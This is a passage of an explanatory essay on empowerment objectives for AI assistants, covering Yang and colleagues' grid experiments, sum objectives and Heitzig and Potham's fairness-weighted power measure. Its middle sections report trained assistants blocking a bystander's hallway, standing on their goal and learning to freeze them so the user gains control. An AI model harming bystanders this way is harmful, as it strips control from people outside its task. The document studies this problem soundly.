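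*CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, similarly multiplies an agent's influence on another's next action by the value of that action to the team. If the team's score depends on whether Ben finds his meeting, either method would stop rewarding Ana for misdirecting him or locking the right room. But both would still reward her as much for locking the wrong room as for pointing to the right one, because the team does equally well in both cases.

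An influence reward with no link to a task can also lead to empty communication. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, points out that agents can earn a high empowerment reward by exchanging arbitrary messages that achieve nothing. If replying uses energy, an agent may stop replying, which lowers the other's empowerment. Ana then has less control over Ben's replies because he has used his freedom to ignore her.

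Researchers have begun to apply influence rewards to language models. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Among Us, a game in which players discuss which of them is secretly an impostor, and found that a reward for winning carries very little information about whether a message worked. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes a separate reward for messages that change other players' later beliefs or decisions. Players in such games often win by misleading each other. A misled player can still vote for anyone, so a measure of their empowerment over the vote would not fall.

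## What happens to a bystander when an assistant empowers one user?

An assistant can reduce Ben's control even if it gets no reward for influencing him. If its only objective is Ana's empowerment, it will accept any loss to Ben that brings her a gain. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a one-page conference abstract, raises this problem for caregiving. Empowerment is an attractive objective there because carers often want to support someone's general independence and not just help with one task. But a robot in a home also affects relatives and other carers.

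In November 2025 the same three researchers posted a full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, with experiments on simulated people in a grid. They later revised it with a fourth author, Claire Jie Zhang, and retitled it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The revision has a theorem and many more test layouts, and some of its results differ from the first version's.

### Disempowerment relative to a reference

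Yang and colleagues model three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant that cannot see either person's goal. At every step t they take the bystander's effective empowerment over the next few steps, E_B, and add it up over the episode, with a discount factor γ that gives later steps less weight:

$$J_B(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, E_B(S_t;\pi_A)\Big]$$

Here π_A is the assistant's policy. Training maximizes the same sum for the user, J_U, and the researchers only measure J_B. Disempowerment is the difference between the bystander's total under a reference policy and under the learned one:

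$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive.

Older measures of side effects differ slightly from empowerment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), for example, compares the states reachable from the current state with those reachable from a baseline state. Suppose a faulty lift stops at random floors, whichever button Ben presses. He may still arrive at any floor, so reachability is unchanged, but he no longer controls where he goes, so his empowerment over his destination is zero. Yang and colleagues chose empowerment to capture losses of this kind.

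Their reference is an assistant that acts uniformly at random, and this choice affects which assistants count as harmful. Suppose Ben has 3 bits of empowerment when he is free and none when a box shuts him in, and a random assistant's pushes change his situation in a quarter of episodes. The table gives his average loss under two learned assistants.

| Reference assistant | Ben starts shut in and the learned assistant ignores him | Ben starts free and the learned assistant shuts him in a fifth of the time |
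|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.75 bits | −0.15 bits (a gain) |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0.6 bits |

With a random reference, an assistant that merely fails to free Ben disempowers him, while one that sometimes traps him can appear to help.

Doing nothing is not always a better reference. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. A robot standing idle in a hallway still blocks it, so doing nothing differs from having no robot. A designer could instead compare outcomes with the starting state. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave an agent a reward that fell if it left others with worse prospects than they had at the start, but did not rise if it improved them. Such an agent would have no reason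 to free Ben if he started out shut in.

### When helping the user costs the bystander

Yang and colleagues' theorem gives a condition under which the learned assistant must disempower the bystander. It uses Q_B(s, a; π), the total empowerment the bystander can expect if the assistant takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The bystander's loss from an action is

$$\ell_B(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_A^{\text{ref}}}\big[Q_B(s,a';\pi_A^{\text{ref}})\big] - Q_B(s,a;\pi_A)$$

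The user's gain, g_U, is the same difference calculated for the user, with the sign reversed. An action is a local tradeoff action if the user gains at least δ_U and the bystander loses at least δ_B, with both thresholds above zero.

Write H(s) for the set of these actions in state s, and d(s) for how often the learned assistant visits s, with later visits discounted. The excess tradeoff mass is

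$$\eta = \sum_s d(s)\,\big[\pi_A(H(s)\mid s) - \pi_A^{\text{ref}}(H(s)\mid s)\big]_+$$

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. This is how much more often the learned assistant takes tradeoff actions than the reference assistant would in the same states. If ε_out is the most the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does, then the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever

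$$\eta\,\delta_B > \varepsilon_{\text{out}}$$

The proof compares the bystander's losses with their gains. Each excess tradeoff action lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least δ_B, so together these actions lower it by at least ηδ_B. The rest of the assistant's behaviour raises it by at most ε_out. If ηδ_B is larger than ε_out, the bystander ends up with less empowerment than under the reference.

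Adding the losses in this way can overstate them, because each one already covers the bystander's whole future. Suppose the assistant stands in a doorway for ten steps and Ben loses one bit at each step, while the reference assistant would have moved away at once. His loss is ten bits counted from the first step, nine from the second, and so on. These add up to 55 bits, though he loses only ten. The argument is most reliable when one action does the damage, or when the assistant does almost nothing to benefit the bystander.

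The condition can also miss severe disempowerment. If the learned assistant will shut Ben in no matter what it does now, every available action may count as a tradeoff action. The reference assistant then takes tradeoff actions as often as the learned one, so η is zero. Because η depends on the learned policy, the theorem cannot predict whether training will produce an assistant that behaves this way, and finding out requires an experiment.

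### Closing a bottleneck

In the concrete case that Yang and colleagues analyse, the assistant can close a bottleneck, a narrow passage that the bystander must go through to reach much of the environment. A single push of a box can therefore remove many of the bystander's possible futures.

Suppose the assistant has one chance to push a box into Ben's hallway, and nobody can move the box afterwards. Ben can reach eight cells if the hallway is open and two if it is blocked, so blocking it lowers his empowerment from 3 bits to 1. He loses 20 bits over the remaining ten steps. Ana gains 10 bits, one per step, because the box is no longer in her way.

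The random assistant pushes the box 20% of the time, which reduces Ben's empowerment by 4 bits on average. If a push is guaranteed, he loses 20 bits, so his loss relative to the random assistant, δ_B, is 16 bits. If the learned assistant pushes 90% of the time, η is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and ηδ_B is 11.2 bits. When it doesn't push, Ben is 4 bits better off than his average with the random assistant. The theorem applies because 11.2 is greater than 4. Ben's actual disempowerment is 14 bits, because he loses 18 bits on average with the learned assistant and 4 with the random one.

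A local tradeoff action may not be the only way to help the user. In one of the first version's layouts, the assistant stood next to a box, between the user and the rest of the grid. It pushed the box right, which let the user out but blocked the hallway the bystander needed. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant could also have pulled the box back later, but never did. Most of the harm in this layout therefore came from the assistant's indifference to the bystander, not from a lack of space.

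### Four assistants in hand-designed grids

Yang and colleagues call their set of environments Disempower-Grid. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal cell, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes and walls block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. In the first version, the researchers trained the two simulated people alongside an assistant that acted randomly, then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant. Each of the four levels of capability had its own example layout.

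| Assistant's abilities | Result in the example layout |
|---|---|
| Walks around, pushes and pulls adjacent boxes | Blocked the bystander's hallway and left it blocked |
| Walks around, can only push | Helped the user less, but disempowered the bystander about as much |
| Has no body, moves any box on the grid | Disempowered the bystander |
| Same, and can freeze the bystander for four steps | Learned to freeze the bystander |

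The results were statistically significant for each of four training objectives that measured the user's control or choice without reference to goals. In the last layout, the assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on, although the researchers had not rewarded it for freezing anyone. When it froze the bystander more often, the user tended to have more empowerment and the bystander less.

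Freezing the bystander can help the user because a motionless bystander adds no noise to the user's channel. If the bystander is out of the way, the user can also move freely through the rest of the grid.

These layouts show that disempowerment can happen, but not how common it is. The researchers designed them around a narrow hallway and started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as large as possible. They tried 110 variations of the first layout and found disempowerment in 106, but all 110 had the same walls, boxes and starting positions.

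### Disempowerment in 400 generated layouts

For the revision, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on 5-by-5 grids and measured empowerment over three steps. They again compared four levels of capability, this time with two training objectives. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination of capability and objective. The rate differed greatly between objectives on the same layouts, so the layout alone doesn't determine whether the bystander loses control.

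The researchers describe four ways this happened. An assistant with a body sometimes stood on the bystander's goal. The bystander can then lose every point while their empowerment barely changes. In the middle of an empty 5-by-5 grid, someone who can step in four directions or stay put can reach 21 cells in three steps, which is 4.39 bits. If the assistant occupies one of the farthest cells, 20 remain, or 4.32 bits. The bystander loses much more empowerment if the assistant's body also blocks the way to other cells.

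An assistant could also create the bottleneck itself, by moving boxes out of the user's way and into positions that narrowed the bystander's path. In other layouts, it left the bystander trapped. The comparison with a random assistant matters most in these layouts, because an assistant that moves boxes at random will occasionally free a trapped bystander by accident. The learned assistant then compares badly even if it never touched the bystander's boxes.

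The last way was to freeze the bystander, which leaves them with no control wherever the boxes are. Yet disempowerment was slightly less common when the assistant could do this (27% of layouts) than when it could not (31%).

Freezing the bystander helps the user only if the bystander would otherwise get in the way, so in many layouts the assistant may have little reason to do it. The difference is also small. If the two rates came from separate samples of 400 layouts, chance alone would produce a gap of at least four points about one time in five.

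The two versions' results on freezing are compatible. The first version showed that an assistant can learn to freeze a bystander in a layout where freezing is advantageous, and the revision showed that adding this ability did not make disempowerment more common across many layouts. The versions also define disempowerment differently. The first compared the start of training with the end, and counted a layout as disempowering only if the user's empowerment rose while the bystander's fell. The revision requires only that the bystander has less empowerment than under the reference, so it also counts cases where the assistant harms both people.

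These rates all depend on how the researchers chose the layouts. They generated layouts in which boxes could trap the user at the start, which gives the assistant a lot to do. Du and colleagues had also tested their assistant on people trapped by blocks, reasoning that they need help most. That is a sensible test of whether an assistant is useful, but in an office where the manager can already do almost anything, an assistant would have less reason to rearrange the rooms. The rates also count layouts, so they don't measure how many bits of empowerment a typical bystander lost.

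### An estimate based on one action

The formula for effective empowerment covers a person's whole sequence of actions under their actual policy. In the revised experiments, the simulated people plan routes with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. Someone who always takes a shortest path to a known goal is so predictable that, by the formula, they have almost no effective empowerment for an assistant to reduce.

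The experiments therefore vary the person's first action instead, draw the later ones at random, and measure how much the final state reveals about the first action. This describes what the person could influence by moving differently, which is closer than the formula to the everyday idea of losing options. But it leaves out most of a person's control. On an endless open grid, a person with the same five moves can reach 25 cells in three steps, or 4.64 bits. If the person chooses only the first step and the next two are random, the figure is 0.71 bits, because the random steps often undo or hide the first one.

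The estimate also gives little weight to anything that takes several deliberate steps. If Ben can leave a room only by going left, up and left again, random moves will rarely get him out, so blocking that exit changes the estimate very little. An obstacle beside him changes it much more. A freeze has the largest effect, because his first action does nothing, even if he can move again one step later. The method may therefore exaggerate brief interference nearby and understate the loss of a distant exit.

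The three-step horizon has a similar effect, though the total over the episode partly offsets it. A blocked hallway ten cells away doesn't lower Ben's empowerment now, but it does once he gets close. If his planned route doesn't go there, the measure may not register the loss.

### Why greater capability did not steadily increase harm

In the experiments, harm to the bystander did not rise steadily as the assistant gained abilities. Part of the reason is that a more capable assistant could not always do everything a weaker one could. A bodiless assistant has more power over boxes than a walking robot because it can move any of them, but it cannot block people by standing in a hallway or on someone's goal.

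A more capable assistant also has more ways to help the user without harming the bystander. Suppose the assistant has to move a box out of Ana's way, and one of the cells where it could put the box is in Ben's hallway. If it picks at random between two cells, it blocks Ben half the time, but with six cells it blocks him only one time in six. For the same reason, restricting the assistant can make things worse. In the first version, the assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than the one that could also pull them, but it did about as much harm.

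This works only if the assistant is indifferent between the cells. If blocking Ben gives Ana even a slight advantage, for example by keeping him out of a room she might want to use, an assistant that maximizes her empowerment will block him every time. A more capable assistant is better at finding such advantages. Yang and colleagues conclude that with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help the user and do less unintended harm. Capability only makes the harmless option available, so the objective has to give the assistant a reason to choose it.

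### Would it help to infer the user's goal?

An assistant can faithfully increase its user's control and still harm someone else. For this reason, Yang and colleagues challenge the assumption that an assistant is safer if it doesn't have to guess its user's goal.

An assistant that infers goals might interfere with bystanders less because it has less reason to rearrange things. Suppose two boxes shut Ana into a corner and her goal lies beyond one of them. An assistant that knows her goal moves only that box, while one that maximizes her empowerment moves both and keeps moving boxes as long as this lets her reach more places. The additional moves make it more likely that a box will end up blocking Ben's hallway.

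But knowing Ana's goal doesn't protect Ben either. If the quickest way to clear her path is to push a box into his hallway, the goal-inferring assistant will do that too, even if another route is only one step longer. It may also reduce Ana's options to get her to the goal sooner, and an assistant that places no value on its own user's spare options is unlikely to preserve a bystander's. If it guesses her goal wrongly, it can block Ben without helping her. Which assistant does more harm depends on the layout, how often the goal changes and how well the assistant can infer it. Neither has any reason to leave Ben's hallway open unless its objective includes his interests. The first version suggests combining empowerment with inference about people's general goals or about social norms, such as not leaving furniture in a corridor.

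### Bystanders who don't react

The simulated bystander never learns from what the assistant does. A real colleague who keeps losing a meeting room might book earlier, complain to the manager or switch the assistant off. These responses could restore some control, so the experiments may overstate the lasting harm. People can also respond in ways that make the loss less visible. If Ben stops trying to use the hallway, a measure based on his actual behaviour will no longer show that the box is blocking his exit.

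Yang and colleagues held the people's behaviour fixed to separate the assistant's effect from everyone else's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues made the same simplification, which turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning, where one agent learns in an environment whose rules don't change. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it. Most of the damage depends on the other workers being unable to ask for the tool back.

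Offices and homes also involve losses that a grid cannot represent. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of language-model assistants built around one user and recorded 123 cases in which other people became involved. In 100 of these, the person used the assistant or communicated through it. Only 23 involved people indirectly, for example because a microphone picked up their voice or a user's email mentioned them. The harms to people involved indirectly included exposure of private information, distraction and damage to their reputation.

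Some of the problems in the review resemble the example of the manager's scheduling assistant. Scheduling agents committed to plans before finding out when everyone was available, and agents that gathered information for one person could burden colleagues with requests. But Chen and colleagues classify these problems by type and don't measure how many options anyone lost, so the review cannot show how often an assistant disempowers people in Yang and colleagues' sense. A firm could test the scheduling example by counting the rooms and hours each colleague could book before and after the manager started using the assistant.

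## What does an assistant do if it adds its beneficiaries' empowerment together?

A simple way to give an assistant a reason to leave Ben's hallway open is to put his empowerment into its objective beside Ana's. Yang and colleagues tried this as a remedy for disempowerment. Their assistant maximizes

$$J_{\text{sum}}(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(w_U\,E_U(S_t;\pi_A) + w_B\,E_B(S_t;\pi_A)\big)\Big]$$

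with the weights w_U and w_B equal. This is the sum objective.

Yang and colleagues call this sum "joint empowerment" and cite van der Heiden and colleagues, who used that name for the capacity of a single channel from everyone's combined actions to the next state. The two measures can favor opposite choices, as in the shared room with two temperature dials. The group's channel carries 2.48 bits if both people use their dials independently and 2 bits if only one does, but their individual empowerments add up to 0.95 bits in the first case and 2 bits in the second. An assistant that maximizes the sum therefore has a reason to lock one of the dials, while one that maximizes the group's capacity leaves both working.

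### Switches, rooms and dials

What the assistant does depends on how the two people's control is linked.

| Arrangement | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four switches, two each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Four switches, all Ana's | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight rooms, four each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Eight rooms, seven for Ana | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Two dials, both in use | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Two dials, Ben's locked | 2 | 0 | 2 |
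| Two dials, taking turns | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the switch example, every division gives the same total empowerment, so incidental details determine which one the assistant chooses. If a fault on Ben's side reverses his lamps at random 11% of the time, each switch gives him half a bit of empowerment but would give Ana a whole bit, so the assistant gives her all four. If the totals are equal and moving a switch carries any penalty for the assistant, it keeps whatever division it finds, even if one person has all four switches.

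Estimation error can also affect which option the assistant chooses. Suppose it estimates each person's empowerment by simulating eight random choices and counting how often each result occurs. When two people have two switches each, its estimates add up to 3.4 bits on average. When one person has all four, its estimate averages only 2.6 bits, because eight trials can't reveal sixteen patterns. This error happens to favour equality. When outcomes are noisy, small samples tend to inflate this kind of estimate instead, especially for the person with the most options.

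In the rooms example, the assistant divides the space equally between the two people. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them, so it picks the division with the largest product, and 4 × 4 is more than 7 × 1. If it can take down the partition and let each person see where the other is, the total rises to 5.61 bits.

The dials are the worrying case. Locking one person's dial gives a total of 2 bits, while letting both people act gives less than half that. Taking turns also gives 2 bits, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the arrangement that most people would call fair. The tie breaks easily. If Ben's dial has a maximum power of 10 and Ana's has 15, locking Ben's gives 2 bits and equal turns give 1.86, so the assistant locks Ben's for good. Taking turns gives a higher total than locking only if people can save up power while they wait, which raises the total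 to 2.48 bits when the dials are equal.

Radio engineers know this pattern well from trying to maximize the total data rate of senders that interfere with one another. For two senders, *The Extremal GDoF Gain of Optimal versus Binary Power Control* (2022) cites an established result that the highest total can always be reached with each sender at either full power or zero, whatever the signal strengths. With more senders, intermediate settings can do better. *Optimality of binary power-control in a single cell via majorization* (2011) studies many senders with one receiver. Its simulations suggest that almost nothing is lost by considering only two options, where either the sender with the best connection transmits alone or everyone transmits at full power.

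Full power for everyone gives the largest sum when interference is weak, for example when only a tenth of the power leaks through the wall between Ana's and Ben's rooms. Shah and colleagues' linked pendulums present a similar choice, because an agent generally has less empowerment when both pendulums are upright than when it dominates. The sum is larger with both upright only if the two agents' empowerments add up to more than a dominant agent's empowerment plus whatever the other agent has left.

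### The trial in Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues tested the sum objective on the 110 variations of their hallway layout. Each person scored by touching a key and then reaching a goal. Both could stand on the goal at once, so the scoring didn't make them compete.

In the 106 layouts where serving only the user disempowered the bystander, the sum objective raised the bystander's empowerment about half the time and did not change it significantly in the rest. The reported figures are 52% and 48%, but an appendix to the first version of the paper counts 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which would swap them.

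In the layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was only 2.08% higher than under an assistant that acted at random. In the remaining layouts it was 0.59% lower, a difference that chance could explain. So the sum objective mostly prevented a loss and gave the bystander little extra control. That is still better than Yang and colleagues had predicted, since they expected that simply adding the bystander's empowerment would not fully solve the problem.

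When the assistant added the two people's empowerment together, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned significantly less than when the assistant served the user alone. In the original hallway layout, both people still had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

An assistant that adds Ana's and Ben's empowerment protects Ben only when he would lose more than Ana gains. In the earlier bottleneck example, when the box was pushed into Ben's hallway, Ana gained 10 bits over ten steps and Ben lost 20, so this assistant would leave the box alone. But if the same push released Ana from a single cell into an area of eight cells, she would gain 30 bits, and the assistant would block Ben's hallway.

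The trial covers a narrow range of cases, because all 110 layouts are variations on one grid and the assistant could only walk around and move adjacent boxes. People in these grids gain and lose cells they can reach, much as Ana and Ben gain and lose rooms, and adding empowerment works best in cases like these. A test using the assistant that can freeze people would be more revealing, because freezing someone in the grid is equivalent to locking a dial.

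### What equal weights assume

If the assistant weights everyone equally, one bit of empowerment for the bystander counts as much as one bit for the user. A user who bought the assistant, or who needs it to get out of bed, has no priority over someone passing through the room. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize.

The user's influence also shrinks as the number of bystanders grows. Suppose a manager would gain 1.9 bits from exclusive use of a meeting room, and twenty colleagues would each lose 0.1. The losses come to 2 bits, so the assistant refuses, though no colleague would notice much difference. The assistant would also take away one person's last 1.9 bits if that gave twenty others 0.1 bits each. A plain sum counts a person's last bit the same as their tenth, which inequality-averse rules try to correct.

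Giving bystanders some weight can be in the user's own interest. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and uses and studies assistive robots. Evans says that however much a device helps the patient, nobody will use it regularly unless it makes the caregiver's life a lot easier. That is a reason to give the caregiver some weight, but it doesn't settle how much.

### Is a bit worth the same to everyone?

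Adding two people's bits makes sense only if the bits measure the same thing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an upper limit on a person's empowerment, when the whole course of events counts as the outcome:

$$\mathfrak{E} \le T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$$

where T is the number of steps and |𝒜| is the number of actions available at each one. A nurse with five possible moves can have up to 6.97 bits over three steps. A patient who can only press a call button or leave it alone can have at most 3. If the assistant can give one of them full control over their surroundings, the sum favours the nurse, who needs the help less.

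Speed has a similar effect. Suppose Ana and Ben are each shut in a single cell on an endless open grid, and the assistant has time to release only one of them. In the period over which the assistant measures empowerment, Ana can take five steps and Ben, who walks slowly, can take three. If released, Ana could reach 61 cells (5.93 bits of empowerment) and Ben could reach 25 (4.64 bits), so the assistant releases Ana. It would also release Ana if they walked at the same speed but a designer happened to have set a longer measurement period for her.

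Differences in empowerment that the assistant can't change don't affect its choice. If Ana has a private panel of ten switches that the assistant can't affect, she has ten extra bits under every option, and they cancel out when the assistant compares options. An assistant that maximises the sum favours whoever would gain the most bits, who may not be the person who already has the most. The danger is that it spends its effort on the people who are easiest to empower.

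Something can add many bits to a person's empowerment and still give them little help. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has three steps and four possible goals. A board of seven toggles has no bearing on any of the goals, but the person can flip one toggle or none at each step, which allows 512 histories, or 9 bits. A useful interface lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Now suppose an assistant can either give Ana the toggle board or give Ben the useful interface, and the other person gets nothing. If it adds their bits, it gives Ana the board, which doesn't help her reach any goal, because 9 bits is more than the 3.70 it could give Ben.

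Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, treat comparability between people as a design requirement. They start from the probability that a person would reach each goal they might have. These probabilities run from 0 to 1 for everyone, which is meant to rule out "utility monsters", people whose numbers are so large that a sum gives them everything. A person's power is then

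$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where V(g) is the probability of reaching goal g, and an exponent ζ above 1 makes reliable success count for more.

This improves on raw bits, because toggles that serve no goal add nothing. But the total still depends on the list of goals. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, so if a designer replaces "be in the library" with "be in the library with the lamp on" and "be in the library with the lamp off", the library counts twice. Heitzig and Potham decided against treating each exact state as a goal partly because the measure would then behave badly as the world model became more detailed. Their broader goals reduce the problem, but someone still has to write lists that are fair to both people.

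People also differ in how many options they can handle. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that an assistant maximizing channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible. Their model allows for people who make more mistakes on longer menus. With one plausible setting, a person finds the item they want 60% of the time on a menu of six and 11% of the time on a menu of sixty. Moving to the longer menu raises channel capacity from 2.58 to 5.91 bits, but the person's power by Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ = 2, falls from 1.09 to −0.43 bits. An assistant that adds up capacities would count the longer menu as a gain of more than three bits and might take something useful from someone else to provide it.

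### A finer sensor reverses the choice

A person's empowerment over what they observe depends on the sensor as well as on their abilities. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that, when outcomes are certain, an agent's empowerment over what it observes matches its empowerment over the world only if the sensor can tell apart the outcomes the agent would use to achieve that empowerment.

Suppose Ana has two rooms and Ben has four, and the assistant can open an annexe of two more rooms for one of them. Each annexe room has a lamp with four settings, and the other rooms have no lamps.

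| What the sensors register | Gain if Ana gets the annexe (bits) | Gain if Ben gets it (bits) | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room only, for both | 1 | 0.58 | Ana |
| Room for Ana, room and lamp for Ben | 1 | 1.58 | Ben |
| Room and lamp, for both | 2.32 | 1.58 | Ana |

When only rooms count, the annexe raises Ana's outcomes from two to four and Ben's from four to six. If Ben's sensor also registers the lamp, each annexe room offers him four outcomes, so the annexe raises his total from four to twelve, and the assistant gives it to him. The building and what each person can do are the same in every row.

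Giving both people the same sensor restores the original choice, but identical sensors aren't always right. If Ben paints and Ana only needs somewhere to take phone calls, light matters to him and not to her, and the second row may describe them best. If the designer just has better data on Ben, the difference in the second row comes only from how the two were measured. The total is the same in either case, so the designer has to know why the sensors differ before trusting the assistant's choice.

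### Choosing unequal weights

Weights let a designer favour the user without ignoring everyone else, but how well they work depends again on how control is linked. With the rooms, the best division gives each person a share in proportion to their weight:

$$k_{\text{Ana}} = 8\,\frac{w_{\text{Ana}}}{w_{\text{Ana}} + w_{\text{Ben}}}$$

rounded to a suitable whole number. If Ana's weight is three times Ben's, she gets six rooms and he gets two. A designer who thinks that a user deserves somewhat more than a bystander can get exactly that.

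With the switches, as with the game characters, the person with even a slightly larger weight gets all four. With the dials, that person gets permanent use of the room, because unequal weights break the tie between taking turns and silencing one person. No choice of weights makes the assistant let both people act at once. If the weights add up to 1, letting both act is worth 0.48, while locking the dial of whoever has the smaller weight is worth at least 1. To protect Ben in the shared room, a designer needs a different rule or a separate guarantee that he gets a turn.

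Weights could also correct for differences in scale. A designer might divide each person's bits by that person's maximum, so that full control counts as 1 for everybody. The nurse and the patient would then count equally, as would the fast and slow walkers. But this makes each of the patient's bits worth more than two of the nurse's, and the result depends on how the designer defines full control. If someone later gives the patient a tablet with a hundred buttons, the patient's maximum rises and the call button counts for less, even though the patient may need it just as much.

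### Knowing what every bystander could do

To add Ben's empowerment, the assistant has to compute it, which requires a list of his possible actions and a prediction of what each would lead to. Yang and colleagues call this an obstacle when there are several bystanders, because an assistant may not know what each of them can do. It has less chance to learn this about a visitor it may see once than about a user it can watch every day.

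Errors in the assistant's list of the actions each person can take lead to harm. Suppose Ben has a keycard for a side door and the assistant doesn't know it. In its calculation, blocking that door with a cabinet doesn't reduce Ben's empowerment, so it has no reason to put the cabinet elsewhere. Listing actions that a person can't take is just as bad. If the assistant assumes that a visitor in a wheelchair can use the stairs, it will treat a blocked lift as a minor inconvenience.

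The assistant also needs to know how people affect one another, which gets harder as their number grows. In Shah and colleagues' method, the computation needed for each round of updates rises with the square of the number of agents. A program could skip most pairs in their flock because only near neighbours affect one another much. Distance is a poorer guide in a building, where a colleague three floors away may be competing for the same meeting room.

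Somebody must also decide whose empowerment to include. Heitzig and Potham expect that very large applications will run into disputes about who counts, as theories of welfare do. When empowerments are added together, an extra person who doesn't get in anyone's way can only raise the total, because nobody's empowerment can be negative. For example, an assistant that controlled a house's front door would have a reason to let in anyone who would stay in an unoccupied room.

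## Can a fairness rule decide whose control gives way?

An assistant that maximizes the sum of people's empowerment will lock Ben's dial permanently if that raises the sum. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective that also depends on how evenly power is distributed among people. In August 2026, they derived most of it from axioms, which are conditions they think a good measure should meet. The objective measures each person's power, then combines the results with a rule that gives more weight to people with little power. This rule settles some conflicts that a plain sum leaves to chance, but it can still leave one person with no control.

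### Power as the ability to reach goals

To get Ana's power, I, Heitzig and Potham raise her capability for each possible goal, roughly her chance of reaching it, to the exponent ζ, add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm. Capability is 1 for a goal g that already holds in state s. For any other goal, it is lower the longer she would take to reach it:

$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')]$$

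Here s′ is the next state, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and capability is zero if everything ends before Ana reaches the goal. The calculation assumes that she acts with realistic skill, and it averages over the goals other people might have. Ben therefore lowers her power only as far as he is likely to get in her way, whereas in Shah and colleagues' method his mere ability to disturb her counts as noise.

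Power equals empowerment when Ana can bring about each outcome with certainty and each is a separate goal, but the two can differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of outcomes. Her empowerment is one bit, because the result always shows which toss she chose. Her power is also one bit if ζ is 1, but it is zero if ζ is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham suggest, because she cannot reliably get any of the four outcomes.

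They also prove that, for a single choice by a fully rational person with ζ = 1, power is never below empowerment. The lamp that a fault reverses 11% of the time gives its user half a bit of empowerment but 0.83 bits of power, because the user can get either setting with probability 0.89. With a larger ζ, power is at least as large as empowerment minus a penalty for uncertain outcomes. Neither result has to hold for someone who makes mistakes, because mistakes lower power but not empowerment.

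Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states once by empowerment and once by a quantity that rises with individual power. The two rankings agreed on the order of about four in five pairs of states. Capacities are therefore an exact substitute for Heitzig and Potham's measure in the switches and rooms examples, where each outcome is certain, but only a rough one in the dials example.

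### From individual power to a fairness score

The combining rule is

$$P = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where the sum runs over people and ξ, which is above zero, sets how strongly the rule opposes inequality. Each person contributes a penalty that shrinks as their power grows. With ξ = 1, someone with no power contributes 1, someone with one bit contributes a half, and someone with two bits contributes a quarter. The smaller the penalties, the higher the score.

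The anonymity axiom behind this formula means that the score depends on how much power people have and not on who they are, so a user has no priority over a bystander. The independence axiom means that people whose power is the same under two options don't affect which option is better. Together with some milder conditions, these axioms imply that the assistant must apply the same function to each person's power and add up the results.

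Under another axiom, the ranking of options should stay the same if everyone's goals take a little longer to reach. This leaves three kinds of function: a curve that rises ever faster, a curve that levels off, and a straight line, which amounts to adding up bits.

Inequality aversion requires the score to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. This rules out the first two kinds, because a plain sum doesn't change after such a transfer and a curve that rises ever faster makes the score fall. Limited trade-off, which can replace inequality aversion in the proof, requires that some losses to one person be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. With ξ = 1, this applies to any loss of at least one bit. If Ana and Ben start with equal power and an action halves Ben's options, no number of extra options for Ana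 can make up for it.

Another person's gain can still outweigh a smaller loss. Suppose Ben has many options and the assistant takes one away. With ξ = 1, giving two new options to someone who has as many as Ben would make up for this. Someone with twice as many would have to gain five, compared with three under a plain sum.

Adding a person always lowers the score, because everyone contributes a penalty. The score is 1.00 for two people with two bits each, but 0.42 for three. An assistant that maximized this score, unlike one that added up bits, would therefore have a reason to keep people out of a house, even if they wouldn't get in anyone's way. The incentive disappears if the assistant counts the same people whether or not they are in the house.

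### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham prove that taking away one person's last bit cannot be justified by any gain to k others who start with one bit each, provided that

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

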